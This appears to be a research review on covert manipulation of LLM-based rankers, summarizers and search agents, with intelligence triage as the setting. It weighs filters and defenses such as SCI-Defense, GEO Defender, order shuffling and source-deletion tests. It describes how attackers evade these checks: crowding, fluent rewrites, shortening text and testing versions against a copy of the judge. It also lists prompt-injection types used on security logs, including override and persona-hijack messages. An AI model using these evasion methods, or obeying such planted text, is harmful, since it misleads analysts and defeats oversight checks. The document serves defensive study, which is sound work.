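Researchers can measure a covert shift because they have the document before and after the edit, but an agency receives only the edited version. If press release E ranks third, the analyst cannot tell that a plainer version would have ranked sixth.

This matters less for hijacking, because an analyst who finds a command addressed to the model knows that somebody tried to interfere, even without knowing what the ranking should have been.

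An agency that checks a model's grades against human grades could miss a small shift, because the two often disagree on untouched documents. Tamber and Lin compared GPT-4o's scores with human assessors' on a scale from 0 to 3 and found average differences of 0.56 and 0.46 points on two sets of queries. If every disagreement were a single point, the model and the assessors would disagree on about half the passages. An attack that raises a press release from 1 to 2 produces an error of the same size as these ordinary disagreements, and a single point can change a post's priority under OSINT Combine's rules.

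Totals don't help much either. Suppose a model normally rates 28 percent of posts as high priority, and the analyst watches for unusual days. In a batch of 100 independent posts, the number rated high has a standard deviation of:

√(100 × 0.28 × 0.72) ≈ 4.5

A total of anywhere from 19 to 37 posts in the high category would be unremarkable. An adversary who moves three posts into that category changes the total by less than one standard deviation, even though one of those posts may be the first thing the analyst reads.

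Summaries have the same problem. In their deep-research study, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the finished reports looked unusual. They measured how similar in meaning each report that mentioned the invented product or place was to a report on the same question without planted text. They compared this with how similar clean reports on the same topic were to one another.

| Program | Report with planted text and its clean counterpart | Two clean reports on the same topic |
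|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| STORM | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| OmniThink | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The reports with planted text closely resembled the clean ones because most of their content was unchanged. But the last column is a weak comparison, because its pairs answer different questions and would differ more anyway. A better baseline would be two clean reports on the same question, which would show how much reports vary between runs. If two such reports had a similarity of 0.95, a score of 0.86 would look suspicious.

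The test also gives the defender a clean counterpart, which defenders don't have in practice. An agency could produce one only if it already knew which document to leave out.

### A hidden document leaves nothing to inspect

Filters examine the text that the system is processing. When an adversary hides an invoice by crowding it out of the search results, the invoice itself is unchanged, so a filter that examined it would correctly find nothing wrong. The analyst sees a full page of results, as in an ordinary search.

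An adversary needs eight crowding documents to push the invoice from third place out of the top ten, and all eight are open to inspection. If a filter catches each one with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others, it has a 57 percent chance of catching at least one. At 31 percent per document, that chance rises to 95 percent. Crowding is therefore easier to detect than a single edited document, as long as someone notices that the flagged document is one of a group. But the adversary can plant extra documents so that the invoice stays hidden after the filter removes a few.

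A text filter can detect crowding only if the crowding documents contain something suspicious. If a supplier floods the collection with real invoices for other deliveries, they contain nothing for a filter to find. Hiding an invoice by leaving out the yard's name adds no text either. Only a check of the discarded documents could find that invoice, and a random sample of 100 from two million would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of including it.

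### A good average score and a poor filter

GEO-BENCH contains the best evidence that covert text can be detected. Nimase and colleagues asked a language model, Qwen2.5 14B, whether each description contained anything meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They used the model's probability of answering yes as a suspicion score.

The first measure reported was AUROC, the chance that a random edited description gets a higher suspicion score than a random original. Tree search had an AUROC of 0.95. Among the 15 methods, any that raised its targets appreciably had an AUROC of at least 0.70.

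But a working filter needs a single cut-off. The researchers set it so that the judge would flag 6 percent of the originals, the same share that the word list flagged. They then calculated how much of each method's rank gain would remain if the filter replaced every flagged edit with the original text.

| Method | AUROC | Edits flagged | Gain before the filter | Gain after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
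| StealthRank | 1.00 | 100% | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Adding quotations | 0.98 | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 |
| Tree search, text by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 |
| Content improvement | 0.91 | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 |
| Tree search, text by Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88 | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| LLM guidance | 0.83 | 18% | 0.079 | 0.075 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.72 | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 |

An AUROC of 0.91 and a detection rate of 31 percent may seem inconsistent, but a simple case shows how they fit together. Suppose 31 percent of the edits score higher than every original, and the other 69 percent score higher than 87 percent of the originals. Then:

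AUROC = 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.87 = 0.91

A cut-off low enough to catch that larger group would also flag 13 percent of the originals. At a limit of 6 percent, the filter catches only the first group.

The judge was also worst at catching the most effective edits. For content improvement, LLM guidance and authoritative tone, most of the edits it flagged had not raised their targets in the ranking, and it missed more than 90 percent of the targets that these styles moved into first place.

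The detection rate for tree search fell from 60 to 22 percent when Qwen2.5 14B wrote the text instead of Llama 3.1 8B, although the rank gain was almost the same. An agency that tested its filter on one attacker's text could greatly overestimate its protection against another's.

Combining the judge with the word list helped because they caught different edits. When 10 percent of originals were flagged, no rewriting style kept a gain above 0.046, but tree search with text by Qwen kept a gain of 0.081.

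The right cut-off also varied by dataset. When Nimase and colleagues set a cut-off to flag 5 percent of the originals in four datasets, it flagged 43 percent in the fifth, a set of 30 products. An agency handling a mixture of invoices, chats and press articles would have the same difficulty, and might need a separate cut-off for each.

The judge is small by current standards, and the researchers tried only one prompt, so a better judge might catch more. But none of the attackers knew about the judge. One who did could test each version on a similar model and discard those it flagged.

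### Fluent text passes the usual filter

Perplexity filters flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. They are good at catching the garbled strings that gradient methods produce. In GEO-BENCH, adding an STS suffix raised a description's perplexity to about nine times the original, and a StealthRank suffix raised it to more than four times the original.

The more effective methods lowered perplexity instead. Content improvement cut it to 43 percent of the original's, and tree search cut it to about 77 percent. Language models wrote these edits, which made the text more predictable to another language model than the original was. On the dataset with news and web pages, most rewriting styles raised perplexity slightly, but less than the gradient methods did.

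Zhang and colleagues found the same in the deep-research study. They used three measures of fluency to compare 300 search snippets that contained planted text with 300 clean snippets of the same length. The planted snippets tended to be more fluent on all three. A random planted snippet was more fluent than a clean one 67.5 percent of the time by ordinary perplexity, and 61.5 and 65 percent of the time by the other two measures.

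A filter that discards high-perplexity text would therefore discard real users' posts before planted ones. In the shipyard example, it would probably remove the customs brokers' chat, with its slang and abbreviations, and keep the press release.

Reversing the filter to flag unusually fluent text would not be enough. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so 67.5 percent is a weak signal, and the filter would also flag a lot of careful professional writing. Zhang and colleagues measured fluency with GPT-2, a model from 2019, so a newer model might give a somewhat clearer signal.

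### Detectors on unfamiliar material

Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to recognize passages with added queries, keywords or sentences. The classifiers differed only in the added sentences they were trained on, which were random for one and hateful for the other. On the kind of passage used in training, each classifier missed at most about 2 percent of the manipulations it had learned to find and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of unaltered passages. The table shows error rates on that kind of passage and on two other collections, financial posts (FiQA) and research papers about COVID-19 (TREC-COVID).

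| Sentences used in training | Collection | Innocent passages flagged | Random sentences missed | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | DL19 (familiar) | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Random | FiQA | 3.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Random | TREC-COVID | 1.4% | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Hateful | DL19 (familiar) | 0.7% | 26.3% | 0.5% |
| Hateful | FiQA | 12.6% | 12.9% | 0.4% |
| Hateful | TREC-COVID | 1.2% | 23.7% | 5.3% |

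Tamber and Lin stress the failures, such as one classifier flagging 12.6 percent of innocent financial posts. They suggest that it mistook coarse language for hateful content. But the classifier trained on random sentences did better than their conclusion implies, missing 1 percent or less of the added sentences on four of the five unfamiliar collections.

That is good evidence that a classifier can catch crude covert text. A random off-topic sentence breaks the flow of a passage, which a classifier can detect. Bigdeli and colleagues' models wrote fluent sentences that fitted the surrounding text, and Tamber and Lin did not test their classifiers on anything similar. Tamber and Lin cite earlier work in which classifiers caught only the kinds of manipulation they had trained on.

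Tamber and Lin also tried warning the judge, GPT-4o, to give a 0 to passages with irrelevant harmful content and not to give a 3 to passages with unrelated content. Passages with random added sentences then got a 3 about 10 percent of the time instead of 42 percent. But about 90 percent would still pass a threshold of 2, compared with 96 percent before. The warning worked much better on hateful sentences, where the share scoring at least 2 fell from about 78 to 17 percent. The warning also increased GPT-4o's average disagreement with human assessors, from 0.56 to 0.64 points on one set of queries and from 0.46 to 0.56 on the other.

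Detectors for commands similarly struggle with unfamiliar text. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), with false alarms held to 1 percent, a detector called PIGuard caught nearly every command in a well-known benchmark but missed almost every command hidden in the text that software tools return to an AI agent.

Harmless wording also makes commands harder to detect. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors on commands inside ordinary documents. One detector, Prompt-Guard-2, missed 22 percent of the commands with harmful wording and 69 percent of those with harmless wording. Covert text goes further than harmlessly worded commands because it contains no command at all.

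Developers can still correct such errors more easily when detecting hijacking than when detecting these shifts. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Standard probes for commands flagged 92 to 98 percent of harmless texts that were formatted like attacks. Adding such texts to the training data, labeled as harmless, cut this to between 3 and 16 percent in familiar applications. This remedy requires correct labels. People can usually label commands correctly, but two careful analysts might disagree about whether a flattering press release is manipulation.

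### Six hits and 599 false alarms

Even a fairly accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose a service collects 10,000 documents and an adversary has manipulated 20 of them. The service uses a filter with the GEO-BENCH judge's results for content improvement, which flags 31 percent of manipulated documents and 6 percent of innocent ones:

hits = 20 × 0.31 ≈ 6

false alarms = 9,980 × 0.06 ≈ 599

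The filter misses 14 of the 20 manipulated documents. Only about 1 percent of the 605 documents it flags are manipulated, which is about five times the 0.2 percent rate in the whole collection. At five minutes per document, an analyst would need about 50 hours to read all the flagged documents.

The next table repeats the calculation for other kinds of text. The last row uses SearchInject's 83 percent reduction in exposure as an approximate detection rate.

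| What the filter looks for | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Hits | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone | 10% | 6% | 2 | 599 | 0.3% |
| Content improvement | 31% | 6% | 6 | 599 | 1.0% |
| Added quotations | 76% | 6% | 15 | 599 | 2.5% |
| Planted commands | 83% | 0.6% | 17 | 60 | 22% |

Most of the advantage in the last row comes from the low false-positive rate. Even if the judge caught all 20 manipulated documents, only about 3 percent of its flags would be correct, because it would still flag 599 unmanipulated ones. An analyst can also settle most of the 77 cases flagged for commands by reading the documents, but reading a fluent, relevant press release may not reveal whether its author was writing for a ranking model.

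The figure of 20 in 10,000 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Chu and colleagues ran their trained detector on 10,095 live web pages and flagged 8.9 percent as optimized for AI search. If the same share of the service's documents were manipulated, the filter for content improvement would correctly flag about 276 documents and wrongly flag about 547, so about a third of its flags would be right.

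But Chu and colleagues can't confirm which of those pages had been optimized. On their test pages, the detector's false-positive rates for AI-written and human-written text differed by 10.8 percentage points, so it wrongly flagged at least 10.8 percent of one group. Some of the 8.9 percent, possibly a large part, could also be false alarms.

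## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

No tested defense covers every kind of covert manipulation, and a measure that keeps planted text out can also make the system lose more genuine documents. General filters do poorly on fluent text, so researchers have built detectors for particular kinds of manipulation. Other measures work without recognizing the planted text.

| Measure | Helps against | Leaves | Main cost |
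|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting persuasive text | Text that argues for its own item | Confident tone, keyword stuffing, suppression | One model call per document |
| Training a reranker on rewritten pages | Pages rewritten to attract citations | False statements, suppression | Polished honest pages may drop too |
| Shuffling the input order | Advantages of position | Persuasive wording | About 20 runs instead of one |
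| Requiring two kinds of ranker to agree | Text that suits only one kind | Text that suits both | More relevant documents lost |
| Rerunning without one document | One document that sways a summary | Several planted documents with the same message | One extra run per document |
| Blocking or capping sources | Planted text on open sites, crowding by one author | Other sites, networks of accounts | Genuine evidence from the same sources |
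| Checking claims and fields | Unsupported claims, extraction errors | False statements in the original | Evidence is often missing |
| Auditing discarded documents | Suppression on a large scale | A few hidden documents, promotion | Analysts' time |

### A detector that looks for persuasion

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, argue that the most effective attacks on product rankings have a recognizable structure. A fake review written with CORE, for example, describes trying several brands, criticizes the rivals and ends with a verdict. SCI-Defense has a language model score each document from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, appeals to popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors and step-by-step reasoning toward a choice. If the highest of the five scores is at least 0.65, the overall score is the larger of:

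weighted average of the five scores

0.5 + 0.6 × (highest score − 0.65)

The system flags a document that scores 0.55 or more. The judge scores in steps of 0.1, so a single device needs at least 0.8 to trigger a flag. A device at 0.8 gives the document 0.59, while one at 0.7 gives only 0.53.

Two checks that use less compute run alongside the judge. One measures perplexity in windows of ten tokens, so that a short garbled string stands out in a long fluent text. The other compares each document with its rivals and looks for an unusual density of query words, numbers and suggested uses, or for praise that contradicts a product's rating. If any check flags a document, the system moves it to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason.

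An earlier version also measured how similar the candidates were to one another. Yu and colleagues dropped this measure because most attacks weren't unusually similar to the other candidates, and including it lowered the detection rate.

| Text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| CORE fake reviews, products | 100% |
| CORE reasoning, products | 97.5% |
| CORE fake reviews, web passages | 77% |
| CORE reasoning, web passages | 50% |
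| Products with invented quotations | 70% |
| Products with added citations | 13% |
| Products with added statistics | 3% |
| Products described in a confident tone | 2% |
| Honest product descriptions | 1.4% |
| Honest web passages | 0.4% |

Web passages are closer to collected intelligence than product listings are. If 20 of 10,000 documents contained CORE-style reasoning, the rates for web passages would give 10 hits and about 40 false alarms, so a fifth of the flags would be correct, compared with 1 percent for the general-purpose judge in the earlier example. But the false-positive rate is based on only about four false alarms in roughly 960 honest passages. The detector would also be almost useless against a press release that merely sounds confident.

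A cruder option is to alter every document before ranking. In a smaller test with 105 successful CORE attacks, paraphrasing all the candidates blocked 98, and cutting every description to 500 characters blocked 104, as many as SCI-Defense did. Both methods pushed 4 to 4.5 percent of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6 percent for SCI-Defense. They did better than SCI-Defense against simpler rewrites, where paraphrasing blocked 35 of 51 successful attacks and SCI-Defense blocked only 10. Truncation would be risky in triage, because the only important sentence in an intercepted document may come at the end.

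Yu and colleagues leave a full test against an attacker who knows the defense to future work, but they did try shortening CORE texts to the length of honest descriptions, as an attacker might do to evade a length check. Shortening cut the share of targets in the top three from 51 percent to between 17.5 and 19 percent. The detector missed 172 of the 197 shortened attacks that still promoted their target into the top three.

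SCI-Defense shares three of its four authors with CORE. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the items and judged the text, which may have made the attacks easier to detect.

### A reranker that demotes rewritten pages

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* presents a defense from September 2026 called GEO Defender. It deals with web pages that someone has rewritten to attract citations without changing the facts. In the first stage, a small reranker learns from pairs of pages. The original page should outrank its rewritten version, and so should a different honest page on the same query. For each page, the training adjusts a correction:

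correction = log(page's share under the new reranker / its share under the old one)

A page's share is its probability after the reranker's scores for all ten candidates are converted to probabilities. Training makes the correction higher for honest pages than for rewritten ones, and keeps it similar for the two honest pages so that their order changes little. The top five pages then go to the model that writes the answer.

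In the second stage, that model receives advice about which sources to rely on. Another language model drafts the advice by comparing answers that used a rewritten page with answers that avoided one.

The test covered 88 queries and seven rewriting methods, with one rewritten page among ten. Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the defense cut the average share of answers that cited the rewritten page from 50.3 to 6.2 percent. Training used only 36 examples from three of the methods, but the defense also worked on the other four. Honest pages received 94 percent as many citations as they did with no rewritten page in the list, compared with 88 percent without the defense. Answer quality hardly changed on average, though GPT-5.5's answers became slightly worse.

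The reranker alone provides most of the benefit. On GPT-5.5, it cut citations of the rewritten page from 45 to 10 percent and kept honest citations at 99 percent of their normal number. The written advice alone was about as effective against the attack but reduced honest citations to 78 percent. A simple warning about manipulative sources was worse on both measures, with citations of the rewritten page at 36 percent and honest citations at 72 percent of their normal number.

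GEO Defender may go too far, however. Without the defense, the rewritten page reached the top five in 345 of 616 cases, or 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for an average page in a list of ten. The rewriting had kept the facts, so a defense that only canceled its advantage would probably leave many of these pages in the top five, but GEO Defender removes almost all of them. A search company may want to punish manipulation like this, but an intelligence service may need the facts on the page. The defense might also demote pages by honest officials who polish their text with a language model, and the results include no false-positive rate for such pages.

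They also don't include an attacker who knows the defense. The code is public, so an attacker could train a similar reranker, try several versions of a page and keep one that the reranker doesn't demote.

### Shuffling the order and adding a second ranker

*Found in the Middle* (2023) introduced a way to reduce the effect of position in listwise ranking. The model ranks the same documents several times, with the input shuffled each time. A program then finds the ranking with the fewest disagreements in total with those results, where a disagreement is a pair of documents that two rankings put in opposite orders.

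In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested an attacker who can change only the order of 25 candidates and tries 50 orders. The table shows how often this moved an irrelevant film into the top five, and each ranker's quality and cost.

| Ranker | Newly moved into the top five | nDCG@10 | Runs per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listwise model | 12.0% | 0.829 | 1 |
| Average over 20 orders | About 0% | 0.848 | 20 |
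| Model trained to give consistent scores | 0.7% | 0.777 | 1 |
| Model built to ignore order | 0.0% | 0.784 | 1 |
| Pointwise model | 0.0% | 0.763 | 25 short runs |

Averaging scores gave the best rankings but cost 20 times as much. Zhang, Cheng and Chen inferred from how averaged scores behave that this method resists the attack, but they did not repeat the attack to test it. Instructions to ignore the order made no difference in any of the five styles they tried.

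An adversary can seldom choose the order of an agency's list, but a document can still gain a better input position from an inflated retriever score. Shuffling also removes that advantage, but not the effect of the document's wording. GEO-BENCH's rankings already used ten shuffled orders, so tree search's gain of 1.6 places was measured with this kind of defence in place.

An agency can also use shuffling to test a ranker before adopting it. Across 24 combinations of model and subject, the rankers whose results changed most under shuffling were also the easiest to manipulate through order, with a correlation of −0.97 between stability and vulnerability. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) adds that a model's preference between two items may still depend on their order even after the average advantage of each position has been evened out.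 The test should therefore compare rankings pair by pair.

A second ranker of a different kind can catch wording that raises a document's score on only one of them, since different edits work on cross-encoders and language models. The benefit depends heavily on how the agency combines the two. Suppose each ranker passes 90 percent of relevant documents and 30 percent of planted ones, and their errors are independent. If a document must pass both, 81 percent of relevant documents and 9 percent of planted ones get through. If passing either is enough, the figures are 99 percent and 51 percent.

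| Rule | Relevant documents passed | Planted documents passed |
|---|---|---|
| One ranker | 90% | 30% |
| Both must pass the document | 81% | 9% |
| Either may pass the document | 99% | 51% |

Requiring both rankers to agree blocks most promotion but loses almost twice as many relevant documents. It also makes suppression easier, because an adversary who wants to hide a document needs to manipulate only one ranker. Accepting a document when either ranker selects it has the opposite effects. Real rankers share some errors, so adding a second one would change the results less than it does in the table.

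### Rerunning without one document

If an analyst suspects that planted text has tilted a summary, the system can remove each source in turn and run again. *AttriBoT* (2024) gives the standard measure of a source's influence on an answer:

influence = log P(answer | all sources) − log P(answer | all sources except this one)

With natural logarithms, a value of 2 means the model was about seven times as likely to give the answer with the source as without it. Testing ten sources takes 11 runs. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of runs doesn't have to grow with input length if the model's output is sufficiently stable. However, they tested their method only on a small retrieval task.

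Checking only the sources that a summary cites would take less work, but it can miss the source that caused an error. Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, planted a source that made a model give a wrong answer and cite a different, trusted source for it. The planted text needed no instructions, and the correct evidence was still available to the model. Wrong answers rose from 1 to 68 percent. In every case where Guo ran the deletion test, the planted source had the most influence and the cited source had essentially none. An analyst who opened the cited document would find no support for the claim but would not learn where it came from.

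In the earlier invented summary, removing the front company's press release would raise coverage of the incriminating points from 40 to 80 percent. The analyst could conclude that the press release had changed the emphasis, but not that anyone had written it for that purpose. Invoice A should also have a lot of influence, because it answers the question.

The test works less well against several planted documents. If two press releases make the same points, removing either one may change nothing, and removing every possible pair from ten sources takes another 45 runs. The test also can't reveal a document that the search never returned.

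*Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) proposes a score for how much each retrieved document affects the response, and tests it on documents altered to produce wrong answers. The score is calculated from the model's probabilities. An agency that can't get these from a closed model would have to compare the responses themselves, which vary from run to run even when the documents stay the same.

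### Blocking and limiting sources

In their deep-research study, Zhang and colleagues tested the simplest defence against planted posts, ignoring sites with user-generated content. They ran Co-STORM on all 176 questions with and without eight such sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia.

| Average per question | All sites | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
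| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking stops the attack but degrades the reports, though they measured little loss of quality. Co-STORM lost 18 percent of its web addresses and didn't search for replacements, but the quality score fell by only 0.04, or 1 percent of the scale's range.

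They respond that the quality score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, and that the diversity measure doesn't fully capture what is distinctive about personal accounts. Both points are plausible and explain how the test could have missed real harm, but neither is evidence that harm occurred. A better test would have people judge whether each report answered the question, especially on topics such as canceling a contract, where other customers may know the most.

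An intelligence service would probably lose more from blocking. Chat B, between the customs brokers, is user-generated content, and services collect such material for information that official sources don't contain. A blocklist also misses every editable site that isn't on it. Screening the text from editable sites with a language model is less drastic. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would increase model calls by 7 to 11 percent, compared with 33 to 61 percent for screening everything.

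Limiting the number of results per author is better suited to crowding. If eight documents by one author push invoice A from third place to 11th, a limit of two per author would bring it back to fifth. The limit fails if the eight documents appear to have eight authors, which a network like the one that sells promotional articles in China could easily arrange.

### Checking claims and extracted fields

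A detector that reads only a document's text must give the same score to a true statement and to the same words when they are false. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedGEO*, therefore compared product claims with separate evidence from listing records, buyers' reviews and certification registers. They lowered each product's relevance score, which ran from 0 to 100, according to its unsupported claims:

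new score = old score − 40 × (unsupported claims / most claims made by any candidate)

The formula counts only claims that are highly relevant to the query. With labels based on how the researchers had built the texts, products with unsupported claims reached the top three 43 percent of the time instead of 65 percent, while products with supported claims stayed at 75 percent. When the researchers supplied evidence for the unsupported claims without changing the text, the rate for those products returned to 65 percent.

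But the unsupported claims hadn't helped these products in the first place. Plain descriptions of the same products reached the top three 84 percent of the time on this ranker. The experiment shows that the penalty can separate supported from unsupported text, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty can stop an attack that works.

Automatic labeling was also unreliable. Xia and colleagues tried three language models as judges, and all three failed to meet the standard set in advance, mostly because they accepted unsupported claims. The best missed 18 percent of such claims and the worst 73 percent. Even so, using the best judge's labels achieved at least 79 percent of the reduction achieved with the researchers' own labels. Missing evidence may be a bigger problem for an intelligence service, since a leaked document may be valuable because no other record confirms it. When the researchers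 removed the records behind honest claims, the rate of wrongly suppressed products rose by about 31 percentage points.

Checking an extracted field is easier, because the original passage is always available. The model can return the sentence it used for each value, and a simple program can confirm that the document contains that sentence. An analyst who looks up the delivery date in chat B would then also see the condition about the crane. This protects against invented values and lost context.

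Comparing the field with the extracted passage cannot catch a false date that the supplier really wrote. It also fails if software changed or dropped text before the model received it, because the field and the passage would still agree. The comparison should therefore use an image of the page, as the Notion model that resisted all of Li's attacks did.

### Reading a sample of the discarded documents

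All these measures examine documents that the system has kept or at least scored as candidates. To find out what it wrongly dropped, somebody has to read discarded documents. If a share *p* of them are wrongly dropped, a random sample of *n* documents finds at least one with a probability of:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to the roughly two million documents discarded in the shipyard example.

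| Wrongly dropped | Number of documents | Chance that a sample of 300 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 3% | About 30,000 |

At five minutes per document, reading 300 takes 25 hours and reading 3,000 takes 250. The 26 percent chance assumes that the analyst recognizes every relevant document. If the analyst recognizes 80 percent of them, it falls to 21 percent.

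Even if a sample of 300 contains no mistakes, the system could still have wrongly dropped nearly 20,000 documents. Random audits can detect a ranker that fails often, but they are a poor way to find one document that an adversary has hidden. Finding a wrongly dropped document also doesn't reveal why it was dropped, and many such cases would be ordinary retrieval errors.

An agency can improve its odds of finding wrongly dropped documents by sampling where they are most likely to be. Crowding usually leaves a document just below the cut-off. Suppose the system wrongly dropped 2,000 documents, and half of them are among the 20,000 that came closest to passing. One in 20 documents in that group is a mistake, so a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if a supplier leaves the shipyard's name off an invoice, the invoice may rank much lower, so the agency still has to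 draw part of the sample from the whole collection.

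## Do the findings carry over to intelligence work?

The findings carry over best to public material that an agency collects in bulk, and least well to private messages whose writers don't expect a model to read them. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which covert text manipulated an intelligence agency's model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because agencies seldom publish their failures and analysts may never see a document that the model suppressed. The nearest evidence comes from security teams, whose models read a lot of text written by attackers, and from propaganda that reaches public chatbots.

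### What differs from product search

| Difference | Favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker doesn't see the query or prompt | The agency | Text written for one question or prompt often fails on another |
| The attacker gets no feedback | The agency | The best attacks test dozens of versions |
| The collection is closed | The agency | An outsider can't simply edit a page and wait for the model to read it |
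| The agency collects in several ways | The agency | One author rarely controls press articles, intercepts and satellite images |
| The adversary is patient and well funded | The attacker | A state can plant many documents over several years |
| Few others write for the same model | The attacker | Competition does little to shrink the effect |
| Few genuine documents cover the subject | The attacker | Planted text has less to outrank |
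| Agencies may use newer models | Mostly the agency | Some 2026 models resist text that still fools others |

The attacker's lack of feedback probably matters most. In GEO-BENCH, the attacking model's rank gain was about 70 percent smaller without feedback than with tree search, though an attacker could recover some of the difference by practicing on a public model.

Volume is another substitute for feedback. Suppose a text written blind has a 10 percent chance of getting past the ranker. If an adversary plants 20 different versions and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is:

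1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The true figure would be lower, because the same ranker judges all 20 versions, so they would tend to fail together. Each extra version also gives the agency another chance to notice the manipulation.

Keeping its queries secret protects an agency less when the subject is narrow. The shipyard's supplier can guess many of the words an analyst would use. In Sung and colleagues' tests, a few correct words were usually enough to get a planted document into the top ten.

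Outsiders can't add documents directly to a closed collection, but people under surveillance write some of what it contains. How far they can exploit this depends on how the agency collects its material. A front company can be fairly sure that a web crawler will find its press release, but not that the agency will intercept a particular phone call. Adding text aimed at a model to messages would also confuse their intended readers.

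Commercial operators already run long campaigns of the kind a state could fund. Tang and colleagues found that accounts in the Chinese promotional network had published 1,185 articles naming one bicycle brand since June 2024. The network's clients appeared in 52 percent of answers from eight AI services, compared with 68 percent for leading brands in the same categories. This comparison doesn't measure the articles' effect, because nobody knows how often the clients would have appeared without them.

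### Models released in 2026

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 13 models, most of them from 2026, search the web to answer 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers replaced one or three of the ten search results with pages promoting a named brand, and counted an attack as successful if the final answer recommended that brand. The table shows success rates as percentages.

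| Planted material | Results replaced | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Hidden false evidence | 1 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 0 |
| False search snippet | 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Forged institutional source | 1 | 14.2 | 27.3 | 0 |
| Three sources that agree | 3 | 24.8 | 72.7 | 0 |
| Three sources that cite one another | 3 | 37.2 | 65.9 | 0 |

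Hidden instructions almost never worked, while false agreement between sources often did. This comparison is uneven because the two strongest attacks replaced three results and the others replaced only one. Comparing the two kinds of hidden text is fairer, since the researchers changed only the wording. Hidden false evidence worked better than hidden instructions, but most of the difference came from three Gemini models.

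Attack success depended heavily on the model, ranging across all six attacks from zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. In the four families with more than one model tested, the more capable model was more resistant, though Gemini 3.1 Pro was only slightly more resistant than the smaller Gemini models. Tamber and Lin found no such consistent pattern among older models.

A model that resists manipulation on one task may fail on another. Fewer than 1 percent of the attacks on the main questions succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked about skills, which are add-ons that a user can install for an AI agent. When three agreeing sources supported an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted it in 17 of 18 cases. Without any planted text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a genuine product in eight of ten cases. A model that makes this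 error could cause an intelligence service to miss a real leak.

These tests measured whether a model recommended something, which is harder for an attacker to achieve than getting it ranked highly or cited. Recent models are more vulnerable to attacks with those easier goals. In Kong and colleagues' ranking test, CORE's text usually came first on three newer chatbots, and *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* reports that undefended models from 2026 often cited rewritten pages. Because triage depends on ranking, the low rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini are less reassuring for an intelligence service than they look.

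Chen and colleagues also assumed that the search would return the planted pages. Most tests of content optimization make the same assumption, according to *SAGEO Arena* (2026). Such tests therefore tend to overstate how often promotion would succeed in a system that first has to find the document among two million others.

### Security logs, where attackers write the evidence

The closest analogue to intelligence triage is in computer security. Companies keep logs of the requests that reach their networks, and some now have a language model sort the entries, summarize them and suggest a response. Attackers write some of the text the model reads, because the logs record the web addresses they request and the usernames they try.

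Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested four kinds of text that an attacker might leave in such a log:

- A direct override orders the model to ignore its instructions.
- A persona hijack claims to come from an administrator who has already cleared the entry.
- Context manipulation imitates the system's own formatting, for example with a false end-of-log marker and a verdict.
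- An obfuscated payload presents a command as if it were encoded data.

As in intelligence work, the attacker knows that a model will probably read the text but doesn't know the prompt and gets no feedback. Pandey and Bhujang tested all 48 combinations of the four attacks, three tasks and four levels of defense, with 120 malicious entries in each. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, acted as the analyst.

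Direct overrides never got a malicious entry classified as benign, but they did affect up to 15 percent of summaries. Obfuscated payloads failed in every combination. Persona hijacks were the most effective attack on classification and succeeded 68 percent of the time without a defense.

Context manipulation is the closest of the four to covert manipulation because it can work without a command. But a person who read the raw entry would probably notice it, so it is covert only in a narrow sense. The table shows its success rate as a percentage.

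| Defense | Classifying entries | Summarizing entries | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 96 | 39 |
| Labeling log fields as untrusted data | 17 | 75 | 37 |
| Labeling, plus removing suspicious phrases | 22 | 27 | 8 |
| Labeling, plus limiting the output to set forms | 16 | 38 | 10 |

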